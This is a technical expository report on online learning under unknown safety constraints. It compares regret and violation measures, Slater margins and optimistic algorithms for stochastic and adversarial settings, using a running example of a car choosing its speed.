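# Online learning under an unknown safety constraint: what can be guaranteed in stochastic and in adversarial environments

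## What is the learner asked to do, and how is its failure measured?

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory in which a learner makes many decisions in a row and improves as it observes their consequences. There is no separate training phase, so every decision counts towards the score. In the constrained version, each decision yields a reward, which the learner tries to keep high, and a constraint value, whose total it must keep low. The learner does not know beforehand which decisions are safe and finds out only by acting.

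The unconstrained problem goes back to Hannan's 1957 work on repeated games. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) added the constraint. Its decision maker plays a repeated game against "Nature", whose moves it cannot predict, and tries to maximise its average reward while keeping an average penalty under a limit. One of the paper's examples is a radio transmitter that should deliver as many messages as possible on limited average power. Later papers apply the same structure to advertising budgets, recommender systems and self-driving cars. The example below is a car that should reach its destination quickly while limiting its risk.

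### The protocol

The learner plays $T$ rounds. Round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The environment fixes a reward function $f_t$ and a constraint function $g_t$. For every action $x$, $f_t(x)$ is the reward that $x$ would earn, between 0 and 1, and $g_t(x)$ is its constraint value, between −1 and 1. The action is safe in that round if $g_t(x) \le 0$.
2. The learner picks an action $x_t$ without having seen either function.
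3. It earns $f_t(x_t)$ and incurs $g_t(x_t)$.
4. It receives feedback. Under full feedback it sees both functions, and so learns what every other action would have brought. Under bandit feedback it sees only the two numbers for the action it took.

Because step 2 comes before step 4, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes act unsafely, unless it knows an action that is safe whatever the environment does. Many papers allow several constraints and report the worst total among them, but one constraint is enough to explain the ideas.

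In the car example, a round is a trip, and the actions are fast and slow. The constraint value is the trip's accident risk minus the risk the operator tolerates, rescaled for convenience. A fast trip always earns 1 and a slow trip 0.2. On a dry road the constraint value is 0 for fast and −0.5 for slow; on an icy road it is +1 for fast and −0.1 for slow. The learner does not know whether the road is dry or icy when the trip starts. With full feedback, it learns after the trip how risky both speeds were, for instance from a report on the road surface. With bandit feedback, it learns only about the speed it chose.

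### Fixed odds or an adversary

The possible guarantees depend on how the environment chooses the functions in step 1. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) separates two cases. Functions are stochastic if the environment draws them independently each round from one fixed distribution, unknown to the learner. They are adversarial if an adversary picks each one, possibly taking the learner's earlier actions into account. The adversary stands for any environment, hostile or not, so a guarantee that holds against it also holds when the weather changes or other drivers form a new habit.

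The distinction applies to rewards and constraints separately, which gives four combinations. In the car's case, suppose for a moment that the payoff for speed varies too:

| | Stochastic constraint | Adversarial constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reward | Payoffs and ice both follow fixed odds | Payoffs follow fixed odds; ice comes in any pattern |
| Adversarial reward | Payoffs change in any pattern; ice follows fixed odds | Both change in any pattern |

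Whether the constraint is stochastic or adversarial matters more than whether the rewards are. In *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) treat only adversarial rewards, arguing that the real difficulty lies in the constraints and that easier rewards would not change their results. In this report, "the stochastic case" and "the adversarial case" refer to the constraint unless stated otherwise.

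Papers differ in how much the adversary can see. In Bernasconi and colleagues' paper, it fixes all the rewards before the first round. In Castiglioni and colleagues' paper, it sees past actions but not the current one. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) also lets it respond to the current action.

### Regret

A total reward means little on its own, since a bad total may be the fault of bad rounds. The standard yardstick is the comparator: one fixed action $x^*$, chosen in hindsight with the whole sequence of rounds in view. Regret is the comparator's total reward minus the learner's,

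$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x^*) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t).$$

The aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. If rewards are stochastic, papers usually calculate regret using the comparator's expected reward instead of the reward it would have collected on the particular draws.

The comparator is chosen with hindsight, but it takes the same action in every round. Regret also evaluates the comparator on the functions that actually occurred, as Aggarwal explains, which is a limitation when the adversary reacts to the learner. If other drivers brake hard because the car drives aggressively, the cautious alternative is evaluated against the same hard braking, even though a cautious car would never have caused it. Low regret against such an adversary is therefore a weaker claim than "no fixed action would have done better".

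### Why the best constrained action may be a coin toss

Without a constraint, the comparator never needs to be a random mixture of actions. The expected reward of a mixture is a weighted average of its actions' expected rewards, so the best of those actions does at least as well.

The constraint breaks this argument. Suppose half of all trips are icy. Then the mean constraint value is $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$ for fast and $(-0.5-0.1)/2 = -0.3$ for slow. Fast alone is unsafe on average and slow alone earns only 0.2. Now let the car drive fast with probability $p$. Its mean constraint value is

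$$0.5p - 0.3(1-p) = 0.8p - 0.3,$$

which is at most zero as long as $p \le 3/8$. At $p = 3/8$ the car earns $0.2 + 0.8 \times 3/8 = 0.5$ per trip, two and a half times what the only safe pure action earns. The slack of the slow trips pays for the fast ones.

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) make this point geometrically in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*. A MAB, or multi-armed bandit, is the problem of choosing repeatedly from a finite list of actions. The mixtures of these actions form a simplex with the pure actions at its corners. A constraint can cut off corners, and the optimum then lies on the cut. Mixtures are unnecessary in some problems with a continuum of actions. If the car could choose any speed, and reward and risk varied with speed in a suitably curved way, an intermediate speed would do at least as well as choosing randomly between two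 extremes. From here on, "action" includes mixtures wherever the set of actions is finite, and $f_t$ and $g_t$ of a mixture are averages over the actions in it.

### Three comparators

The best action *that satisfies the constraint* is an ambiguous phrase when the constraint changes from round to round. The literature uses three readings of it, and they can lie far apart. Let dry and icy trips strictly alternate, over an even number of trips:

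| Comparator | What it must satisfy | Largest share of fast trips | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on average | constraint values sum to at most 0 | 3/8 | 0.50 |
| Safe in every round | constraint value at most 0 in each round | 1/11 | 0.27 |
| Unconstrained | nothing | 1 | 1.00 |

The second row follows from the icy trips. On those trips a mixture has the value $p - 0.1(1-p) = 1.1p - 0.1$, so $p$ can be at most 1/11, and the large slack on dry trips goes unused. A car that always drives slowly has a regret of $0.3T$ against the first comparator, about $0.07T$ against the second and $0.8T$ against the third. A regret bound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparator it uses.

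Mannor and colleagues, and later Castiglioni and colleagues, compare the learner with the best mixture that is safe on average. This fits a long-term constraint most closely, because the comparator, like the learner, may offset violations in some rounds with slack in others. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, note that such a comparator can do arbitrarily better than one that is safe in every round. For instance, if slow trips in the example earned nothing and a slow trip on ice had a constraint value of 0 instead of −0.1, the comparator that is safe in every round could never drive fast and would earn 0. The comparator that is safe on average would still drive fast on a third of its trips.

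The every-round-safe comparator is nevertheless common in work on adversarial constraints, because regret and violation cannot always both be sublinear against the safe-on-average one. But a regret guarantee against this comparator can be too weak when the constraint is stochastic, even though an adversary could have chosen any random sequence of dry and icy trips. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) explain why in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*. In the stochastic case the proper comparator has to be safe only in expectation, and an algorithm with small regret against the every-round-safe one may fall well short of it, by up to 0.23 per trip for the car.

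In 2019, Liakopoulos and colleagues proposed an intermediate requirement that the comparator be safe in total over every window of $K$ consecutive rounds. Under this requirement, the order of the rounds matters. If dry and icy trips alternate, every window of two trips contains one of each, and driving fast with probability 3/8 meets the requirement for $K=2$. If all the dry trips come before the icy ones, some windows contain only icy trips, and the permitted probability of driving fast falls back to 1/11.

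In the adversarial case, Bernasconi and colleagues measure the learner against the unconstrained comparator, which need not satisfy the learner's safety constraint. This looks unfair, but the learner only has to approach a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the comparator's reward. Regret against this fraction is called $\alpha$-regret.

### Three ways of adding up violation

Regret does not measure safety, and a learner can even lower its regret by violating the constraint. For example, a car that always drives fast has a regret of $-0.5T$ against the safe-on-average comparator, because it collects twice as much reward by ignoring the limit. A second measure, the violation, is therefore needed, and it also has three versions in use.

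*Signed violation* is the plain sum $\sum_t g_t(x_t)$. Safe rounds offset unsafe ones, in whatever order they come.

*Budget violation*, Aggarwal's term, is the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds,

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{1 \le s \le u \le T}\ \sum_{t=s}^{u} g_t(x_t)\Big\}.$$

Within a run, rounds below the limit still offset rounds above it. But the run can start after an early cautious stretch, so staying under the limit early on does not hide a later excess.

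*Positive violation* is $\sum_t \max\{0, g_t(x_t)\}$, the total violation over unsafe rounds, with no offset from safe rounds. Other papers call this strong or hard violation.

Aggarwal separates all three measures with the constraint values −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, over an even number of rounds $T$. The signed violation is 0, since the values cancel in pairs. The budget violation is 1, because a single unsafe round reaches that total and a longer run can't exceed it, as every further +1 comes after a −1. The positive violation is $T/2$. In general, a signed violation above zero is at most the budget violation, which is at most the positive violation.

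Rearranging the same values changes only the budget violation. If all the −1s come first and all the +1s come afterwards, the budget violation rises from 1 to $T/2$, while the signed violation remains 0 and the positive violation remains $T/2$.

The budget measure has a concrete meaning. Imagine a battery that starts full, drains by $g_t(x_t)$ in rounds of overspending and recharges in the other rounds, though never beyond its capacity. Its shortfall $\Gamma_t$ follows the rule

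$$\Gamma_t = \max\{0,\ \Gamma_{t-1} + g_t(x_t)\}, \qquad \Gamma_0 = 0,$$

and the largest shortfall ever reached equals the budget violation. So the battery covers every withdrawal exactly when its capacity is at least that large. A capacity of 1 suffices for the alternating sequence. A credit line that the borrower repays out of later savings works the same way. Signed violation is adequate only if nobody cares about the account before the last day.

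None of this applies to a crash because, as Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues put it, avoiding a collision does not "repair" an earlier one. Positive violation is the measure for such harms, but it is a sum over rounds, so a small total can still include some unsafe trips. Keeping every trip within the limit during learning is a stricter requirement. Some papers call this a "hard constraint", a term easily confused with hard violation.

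Some measures weigh unsafe rounds by their size. *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) sums the squares of the positive parts, so ten excesses of 0.1 count for a tenth as much as one excess of 1, whereas positive violation would count them equally. Squaring suits a machine that tolerates slight overloads. It suits a risk of death much less well, because ten small risks add up to about one large one.

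In the stochastic case, most papers compute positive violation from the learner's mixture and the *mean* constraint, rather than from the action drawn and the conditions in that round. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues explain that otherwise even the optimal mixture would have linear violation. For example, if the car drives fast with probability 3/8 and there is ice on a random half of trips, the mean constraint value is exactly 0, so there is no positive violation. Yet on average the car drives fast on ice in 3 trips out of 16, each with a constraint value of +1. A low positive violation therefore limits the average risk of the learner's mixtures, but not the number of trips that violate the constraint.

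An adversarial constraint may have no mean, so the papers on the every-round-safe comparator apply the formula to $g_t$ itself. Under this measure, even the safe-on-average comparator can have a positive violation. When dry and icy trips alternate, its constraint value is −0.31 on each dry trip and +0.31 on each icy one. These values cancel in the signed sum, but the positive violation adds up to about $0.16T$, while the every-round-safe comparator has none.

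Offsetting can also be a problem for regret. A learner could drive too fast in some rounds, earn more than the comparator, and use the surplus to cancel losses in other rounds. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) therefore also studies *strong regret*, which adds up the learner's shortfalls against the comparator and ignores any surplus.

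### The Slater margin

How difficult a constraint is to learn depends partly on its Slater margin $\rho$, the largest slack by which some action, possibly a mixture of actions, satisfies the constraint. Slater's condition, an old assumption from optimisation theory, is that $\rho$ is greater than zero.

Castiglioni and colleagues define the margin differently in the two cases. If the constraint is stochastic, with mean $\bar g$, then

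$$\rho = \max_x\, \bigl(-\bar g(x)\bigr),$$

and if it is adversarial, then

$$\rho = \max_x\, \min_{t}\, \bigl(-g_t(x)\bigr),$$

so that a single action has to keep the slack in the worst round as well. For the car the slow action attains the maximum both times. Its mean constraint value is −0.3, so $\rho = 0.3$ if ice follows fixed odds of one half. Its value on an icy road is −0.1, so $\rho = 0.1$ if an adversary decides about the ice, even if half of the trips turn out icy as before. One harsh round is enough to shrink the adversarial margin. A learner also cannot read it off from experience, since the first thousand trips may all be dry.

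Papers do not all define $\rho$ the same way. In the adversarial case, Bernasconi and colleagues take the maximum over single actions rather than mixtures of actions, so their margin is never larger, and sometimes smaller, than if mixtures were allowed. The meaning of a statement such as "regret grows with $1/\rho$" therefore depends on which definition is used.

### When a round has many steps

A trip is a chain of decisions, and the car's later position depends on the earlier ones. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability $P(x' \mid x, a)$ of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ after action $a$, and rewards and costs for every state-action pair. One run through the task, of $L$ steps, is called an episode and replaces the round used above. Before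 each episode, the learner chooses a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in every state. The expected total cost of the episode has to stay under a threshold, and cost minus threshold replaces $g_t$.

Take a trip of two steps. At the start the car drives fast or slow. It then comes to a second stretch of road, which is either crowded or clear, and chooses again. A car that started fast catches up with the traffic and finds the stretch crowded with probability 0.8; after a slow start the probability is 0.4. Suppose the policy starts fast half of the time, goes slowly in a crowd and fast on a clear road. It meets a crowd with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. The chance of visiting each pair of state and action is then

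- start and fast, 0.5; start and slow, 0.5;
- crowded and slow, 0.6; clear and fast, 0.4.

These numbers are the policy's occupancy measure, written $q(x,a)$. They add up to 2, the number of steps. If a fast step earns 1 and a slow step earns 0.2, the expected reward is the sum of each probability times its reward, $0.5 + 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.4 = 1.12$. If driving fast has a cost of 0.5 at the start, 0.25 on a clear road and 1 in a crowd, and driving slowly has a cost of 0, the expected cost is $0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35$. The policy is safe under a threshold of 0.5, with a slack of 0.15. Always driving slowly has a slack of 0.5, the largest possible, so $\rho = 0.5$.

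Working with $q$ helps because expected reward and expected cost are linear in $q$ but not in the policy. For example, the chance of speeding in a crowd is the chance of getting into the crowd, which depends on the first decision, times the chance of speeding once there. When the rewards, costs and transitions are known, finding the $q$ of the best safe policy is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. Dividing $q(x,a)$ by the total probability of visiting $x$ then recovers the policy.

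*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions that a table of numbers must meet to be an occupancy measure: the probabilities at each step sum to one, the flow into each state equals the flow out of it, and that flow splits among the next states according to the transition function. The learner typically does not know the transition function, so it has to estimate which occupancy measures are possible as well as which are safe.

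Feedback is also scarcer in a CMDP. With full feedback, the learner sees the rewards and costs of every state and action after each episode. Bandit feedback covers only the states and actions the learner encountered, so a car that meets no crowd during an episode gets no feedback about driving in one.

There are also more ways to define $\rho$. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) requires the slack in the adversarial case at every state and action that the policy visits with positive probability, not just in the episode's total. A policy that takes one risky step and offsets it with several cautious ones can have a positive margin under the usual definition but not under this one.

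## What can be guaranteed when the constraint follows a fixed distribution?

If the constraint values come from one fixed distribution, past rounds are a fair sample of future ones, so the learner's estimates of each action's safety improve with every observation. Regret and positive violation can then both grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses the rewards. The simplest way to achieve these rates is to treat every action as safe until the data rule it out.

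### The optimistic feasible set

We start with full feedback and $K$ actions, and write $\bar g(a)$ for the true mean constraint value of action $a$. Before round $t$, the learner does the following.

1. For each action, it averages the constraint values observed so far. Call the average $\hat g(a)$.
2. It subtracts a confidence width $\xi$, large enough that the true mean almost certainly lies within $\xi$ of the average.
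3. It keeps every mixture $x$ that might be safe, meaning that the lowered value $\hat g(x) - \xi$ is at most zero.
4. It picks $x_t$ from the mixtures it has kept, which form the optimistic feasible set $\mathcal X_t$.

The width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values strays from its mean. For $n$ values between −1 and 1, a width of

$$\xi = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2KT/\delta)}{n}}$$

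is enough for all actions and all rounds at once, except with probability $\delta$. Leaving out the logarithm and the constant, this is $1/\sqrt n$.

In the car example with ice on a random half of trips, the true means are 0.5 for driving fast and −0.3 for driving slowly. Suppose for simplicity that the averages equal these means. A mixture that drives fast with probability $p$ passes the test if $0.8p - 0.3 \le \xi$.

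| Trips observed | Width $1/\sqrt n$ | Largest share of fast trips in the set | True mean constraint value at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.388 | 0.01 |

The set starts out far too generous and closes in on the true limit of 0.375 from above.

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues name two properties that such a set needs. It has to contain the best safe mixture $x^*$ in every round, or the learner could never catch up with the comparator. It must also not be too large, or the learner would violate the constraint too much. Both follow from the widths. As long as they hold, $\hat g(a) - \xi \le \bar g(a)$ for every action, so

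$$\hat g(x^*) - \xi \;\le\; \bar g(x^*) \;\le\; 0,$$

and $x^*$ passes the test, as does every other truly safe mixture. For the mixture $x_t$ that the learner actually plays,

$$\bar g(x_t) \;\le\; \hat g(x_t) + \xi \;=\; \bigl(\hat g(x_t) - \xi\bigr) + 2\xi \;\le\; 2\xi.$$

No mixture in the set can therefore exceed the limit by more than two widths.

A more cautious learner would add the width instead of subtracting it, and so would need evidence of safety before trying anything. It has no such evidence at the start. Algorithms that must be safe in every episode, such as the one in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026), therefore begin with a policy already known to be safe.

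### From widths to √T

The total violation is at most twice the sum of the widths, so the rate depends on how fast $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + 1/\sqrt3 + \dots$ grows. Each term satisfies $1/\sqrt t \le 2(\sqrt t - \sqrt{t-1})$. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the last square root:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{\sqrt t} \;\le\; 2\sqrt T .$$

With $T = 10{,}000$, the sum is at most 200, or 0.02 per round. Constants and logarithms make the actual guarantee much weaker. For two actions and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor in Hoeffding's width is about 5.5, and the bound on the violation is about 2,200, or 0.22 per round. After a million rounds, the bound is 0.025 per round.

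Since $2\xi$ is never negative, the bound also holds for the positive violation. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022), which studies vector actions under linear constraints, treats this stricter measure as essential.

If the rewards are stochastic as well, the learner can be optimistic about them too. It adds a width $\zeta$ to each average reward $\hat f$ and plays the mixture in $\mathcal X_t$ with the highest result. With $\bar f$ for the true mean reward,

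$$\bar f(x^*) \;\le\; \hat f(x^*) + \zeta \;\le\; \hat f(x_t) + \zeta \;\le\; \bar f(x_t) + 2\zeta .$$

The middle step requires $x^*$ to be in the set, because only then could the learner have picked it if it looked better. The regret is then at most twice the sum of the reward widths, and this sum is again of order $\sqrt T$. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) bounds the regret this way.

The Slater margin appears nowhere in this derivation. It is enough that some mixture meets the constraint exactly, with no slack at all.

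### Average risk, not individual accidents

The derivation bounds $\bar g(x_t)$, the mean constraint value of the learner's mixture. It does not limit the number of fast trips on ice, which grows in proportion to $T$ even under the best safe mixture.

This is harmless for some purposes. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues note that a bound on the positive violation also bounds the signed sum of the values actually drawn, with at most an extra term of order $\sqrt T$ for random variation. That is enough for an operator with a yearly budget for fuel or repairs, but not for one who wants to count every fast trip on ice.

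That operator can run the same method on a different constraint, $\max\{0, g_t\}$, under which slack on one trip cannot offset a violation on another. Its mean is 0.5 for fast and 0 for slow, so the only safe choice is always to drive slowly, and the comparator's reward drops from 0.5 to 0.2 per trip. But the expected number of fast trips on ice now grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ instead of in proportion to $T$. No action has a mean below zero under this constraint, so its Slater margin is zero. The optimistic set still works in this case, whereas a method that relies on a positive margin would not.

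### When the learner sees only what it does

Under bandit feedback, a trip at one speed provides no data about the other. The interval for action $a$ therefore narrows with $N(a)$, the number of times the learner has taken that action, rather than with the number of rounds. An untried action has a wide interval, so the learner treats it as possibly safe and keeps it available. This optimism leads to exploration without a separate exploration phase.

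Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, add up the widths action by action. The first time the learner takes an action the width is about 1, the second time $1/\sqrt2$, and so on, which gives at most $2\sqrt{N(a)}$ for that action over all rounds. The counts add up to $T$, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are equal. Hence

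$$\sum_a 2\sqrt{N(a)} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{KT}.$$

For $T = 10{,}000$ this is 283 with two actions and 2,000 with a hundred.

The violation depends on the widths of all actions in the mixture, weighted by their probabilities, while the sum above contains only the widths of the actions drawn. If the learner gives an action a probability of 1%, its estimate for that action will stay imprecise for a long time, but the action's width also has a weight of only 1% in the violation. The two sums are equal on average, and an additional term of order $\sqrt T$ bounds their random difference.

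Bernasconi and colleagues prove a bandit guarantee with explicit constants for adversarial rewards. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the regret of their algorithm is at most $4\sqrt{KT\log(2K/\epsilon)}$, and with $m$ constraints the violation after any round $t$ is at most $53\sqrt{Kt\log(28mKT^2/\epsilon)}$. For two actions, one constraint and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first bound is about 1,400 at $T = 10{,}000$. The second exceeds the worst possible violation until $T$ reaches about 185,000, so a $\sqrt T$ rate alone does not guarantee much about the first hundred thousand rounds. Their algorithm must also handle adversarial constraints, which may explain part of the constant, and we can infer little about typical behaviour from a proof of this kind.

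### Unknown transitions

In a CMDP, the learner also has to estimate which states its actions lead to. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) extends the optimistic set to this case. Before each episode, its algorithm, OptCMDP, computes averages and confidence intervals for the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. A CMDP is plausible if all its values lie within these intervals. The algorithm then looks for the plausible CMDP and policy that together give the highest expected reward while meeting the constraint.

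Choosing the most favourable values is easy for rewards and costs, because they are always the upper end of each reward interval and the lower end of each cost interval. For transition probabilities, the most favourable values depend on the policy. A higher chance of a crowd on the second stretch of road is bad for a policy that speeds through crowds, but may help another policy that slows down in them to stay within the limit. The algorithm therefore has to choose transitions and policy together. The expected cost then contains products of two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

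Efroni and colleagues restore linearity by changing the variables. In place of $q(x,a)$, their program uses $z(x,a,x')$, the probability of visiting state $x$, taking action $a$ and arriving in $x'$. Summing $z$ over all arrival states $x'$ gives back $q(x,a)$. Suppose the data put the chance of a crowd after a fast start between 0.7 and 0.9. The program then requires

$$0.7\, q(\text{start},\text{fast}) \;\le\; z(\text{start},\text{fast},\text{crowded}) \;\le\; 0.9\, q(\text{start},\text{fast}),$$

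which is linear in $z$. The solution yields a policy by division, as with an ordinary occupancy measure.

As before, the true CMDP is among the plausible ones with high probability, so the best safe policy is always a candidate and the program always has a solution. The learner's losses come from the confidence widths of the rewards and costs and from planning with slightly wrong transitions, and both sources of error shrink as visits accumulate. Efroni and colleagues prove that strong regret and positive violation are both of order $\sqrt T$, with a factor that grows with the number of states and the square of the episode length. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues credited them in 2024 with the first algorithm to achieve sublinear bounds on both.

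The method's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. Before every episode, it solves a linear program with on the order of $S^2AL$ variables, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $L$ the number of steps. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is two million variables. A variant in the same paper plans with the average transitions and compensates for the uncertainty in them with a larger bonus on rewards and costs. It needs only about $SAL$ variables, or 20,000 in this example. Its guarantee has the same $\sqrt T$ term, but a considerably larger term that does not depend on $T$. Policy-optimisation methods avoid the linear program.

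### Adversarial rewards do little harm

Choosing the mixture with the best average reward makes sense only if past rewards predict future ones. An adversary can exploit this rule by making whichever action has the best average reward so far give a low reward in the next round. But the estimates of the constraint do not depend on the rewards, so the optimistic set still contains $x^*$ and still shrinks. The learner only has to change how it chooses within the set.

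One way is to move a small step towards the actions that have just paid well and then return to the set. Treat mixtures and rewards as vectors, so that the reward of $x$ is the product $f_t \cdot x$. The learner moves from $x_t$ to $x_t + \eta f_t$, with a step size $\eta$, and takes as $x_{t+1}$ the point of $\mathcal X_{t+1}$ closest to it. The set is convex and contains $x^*$, so this return cannot increase the distance to $x^*$:

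$$\|x_{t+1}-x^*\|^2 \le \|x_t + \eta f_t - x^*\|^2 = \|x_t-x^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, f_t\cdot(x^*-x_t) + \eta^2\|f_t\|^2 .$$

The product $f_t\cdot(x^*-x_t)$ is the regret of round $t$. Whenever it is large, the learner moves closer to $x^*$, and it cannot do that forever. Rearranging the inequality and summing over all rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and the last. The squared distance between two mixtures is at most 2 and $\|f_t\|^2$ is at most $K$, so

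$$R_T \;\le\; \frac1\eta + \frac{\eta K T}{2} \;=\; \sqrt{2KT} \qquad\text{for } \eta = \sqrt{2/(KT)} .$$

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 200. The sets may change from round to round in any way, as long as each contains $x^*$.

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues point out that a guarantee for adversarial rewards also covers stochastic ones, because the rewards drawn differ from their means by a total of at most order $\sqrt T$.

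Yu, Neely and Wei (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, had already reached order $\sqrt T$ for both expected regret and expected violation in problems with a continuum of actions and no states. Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, treated CMDPs with unknown transitions and full feedback on rewards and costs. Their regret and violation are both of order $L|X|\sqrt{|A|T}$, where $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The violation is signed and computed from the costs drawn in each episode. Their proof also assumes a bound on the Lagrange multipliers, which measure how fast the optimal value would improve if the constraint were loosened. This assumption is weaker than Slater's condition. They left bandit feedback to future work.

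*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) solved the bandit version for positive violation. The first of its three algorithms, SV-OPS, assumes only that some policy satisfies the constraint. It combines the optimistic set with a step like the one above, in a form better suited to probabilities.

The learner now sees rewards only for the state-action pairs it visits, and because the rewards are adversarial, it can't fill the gaps with averages from earlier episodes. SV-OPS works with losses (one minus the reward) and divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting that pair. If the car meets a crowd in a tenth of its episodes and the loss there is 0.5, the estimate is 5 in those episodes and 0 in the others, which averages to the correct 0.5. The true probability depends on the unknown transitions, so SV-OPS divides by the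 highest plausible value plus a small constant, which keeps rare visits from producing very large estimates.

| | Rewards | Feedback | Violation | Assumption beyond a safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, OptCMDP | Stochastic | Bandit | Positive, mean costs | None |
| Qiu and colleagues | Adversarial | Full | Signed, drawn costs | Bounded multipliers |
| Stradi and colleagues, SV-OPS | Adversarial | Bandit | Positive, mean costs | None |

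SV-OPS has the same rate as Qiu and colleagues' algorithm, up to logarithmic factors, despite the scarcer feedback and the stricter measure. Most of the bound comes from the unknown transitions. In $T$ episodes the learner makes $LT$ visits, spread over at most $|X||A|$ state-action pairs, so the cost widths add up to order $\sqrt{L|X||A|T}$. Planning with wrong transitions adds $L|X|\sqrt{|A|T}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{L|X|}$, or about 45 for 100 states and 20 steps. It is unclear whether this factor is necessary, because the lower bound on regret that Qiu and colleagues cite, from earlier work on unconstrained problems, is only of order $\sqrt{L|X||A|T}$.

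### Why √T is the limit

No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ regret in general, even when every action is safe. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and two safe actions, which give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.51 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The average of 10,000 such rewards typically differs from its mean by 0.005, so even after the last round the learner has only weak evidence about which action is better. If it plays the wrong one half of the time, it loses $0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 50$. The same argument with a difference of $1/\sqrt T$ gives a loss of order $\sqrt T$ for any $T$. This is the worst case. If the difference were 0.1, a few hundred to a few thousand rounds would be enough to identify the better action.

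Violation is different, because a learner can push it below $\sqrt T$ by being more careful, but this increases its regret. In a variant of the car example, a fast trip has a constraint value of +1 or −1, and a slow trip always has −0.3. In one world, the two values for a fast trip are equally likely, so the mean is 0 and always driving fast is optimal. In another world, the mean is 0.01, so always driving fast over 10,000 trips adds up to a violation of 100, which is $\sqrt T$. The learner cannot reliably tell these worlds apart in 10,000 trips. To be safe in the second, it has to drive slowly on about 3.2% of its trips. If it does the same in the first, it loses 0.8 on each slow trip, about 260 in total. If slow trips had a slack of 0.03 instead of 0.3, it would have to drive slowly on a quarter of its trips and would lose 2,000.

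Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) prove that this trade-off holds in general. If an algorithm keeps its violation below order $\sqrt T$, its regret is at least of order $\sqrt T/\rho$ on some problems. Regret guarantees for such algorithms must therefore depend on the Slater margin $\rho$, unlike the guarantees for the optimistic set.

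## Can the constraint be met in every episode while it is being learned?

The $\sqrt T$ bounds on positive violation allow unsafe episodes, especially at the beginning, when the estimates are poorest. A learner can avoid unsafe episodes if it knows from the start one policy that meets the constraint with some slack. Doing so adds regret, and the added regret grows as the slack shrinks.

### Why the first episode is the problem

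*Replicable Constrained Bandits* points out that in the first rounds the learner has no information from which to select a safe strategy. Suppose a car can take one of two roads, one with a constraint value of 1 and the other with −0.1, and the learner does not know which is which. If it takes the left road with probability $p$ on the first trip, its expected constraint value is $1.1p - 0.1$ if the left road is dangerous and $1 - 1.1p$ if the right road is. These two values add up to 0.9, so for any $p$ at least one of them exceeds the limit of 0 by 0.45 or more.

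Knowing a safe action does not help if that action has no slack. Suppose a third road has a known constraint value of exactly 0. The car can stay on it forever, but even a 1% chance of taking an untested road could push the expected value above 0. So the car never gathers data on the other roads, and if one of them is safe and better, its regret grows by the same amount on every trip. In *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) proved that, without further assumptions, any algorithm that meets the constraint in every round with high probability has linear regret. They also showed that sublinear regret is possible if the learner knows a strategy that meets the constraint with slack.

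Slack also matters for weaker measures of safety, such as budget violation. Aggarwal considers a learner that observes constraint values with noise and knows only an action that is exactly at the limit and so has no slack. Any such learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ on every problem must have a budget violation of order at least $\sqrt{T\log T}$ on some problems, even when the constraint never changes.

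Stradi and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that the learner knows a strictly safe policy, because many applications have a "do-nothing" option. A car, for example, might drive very slowly or not at all.

### Mixing in a safe baseline

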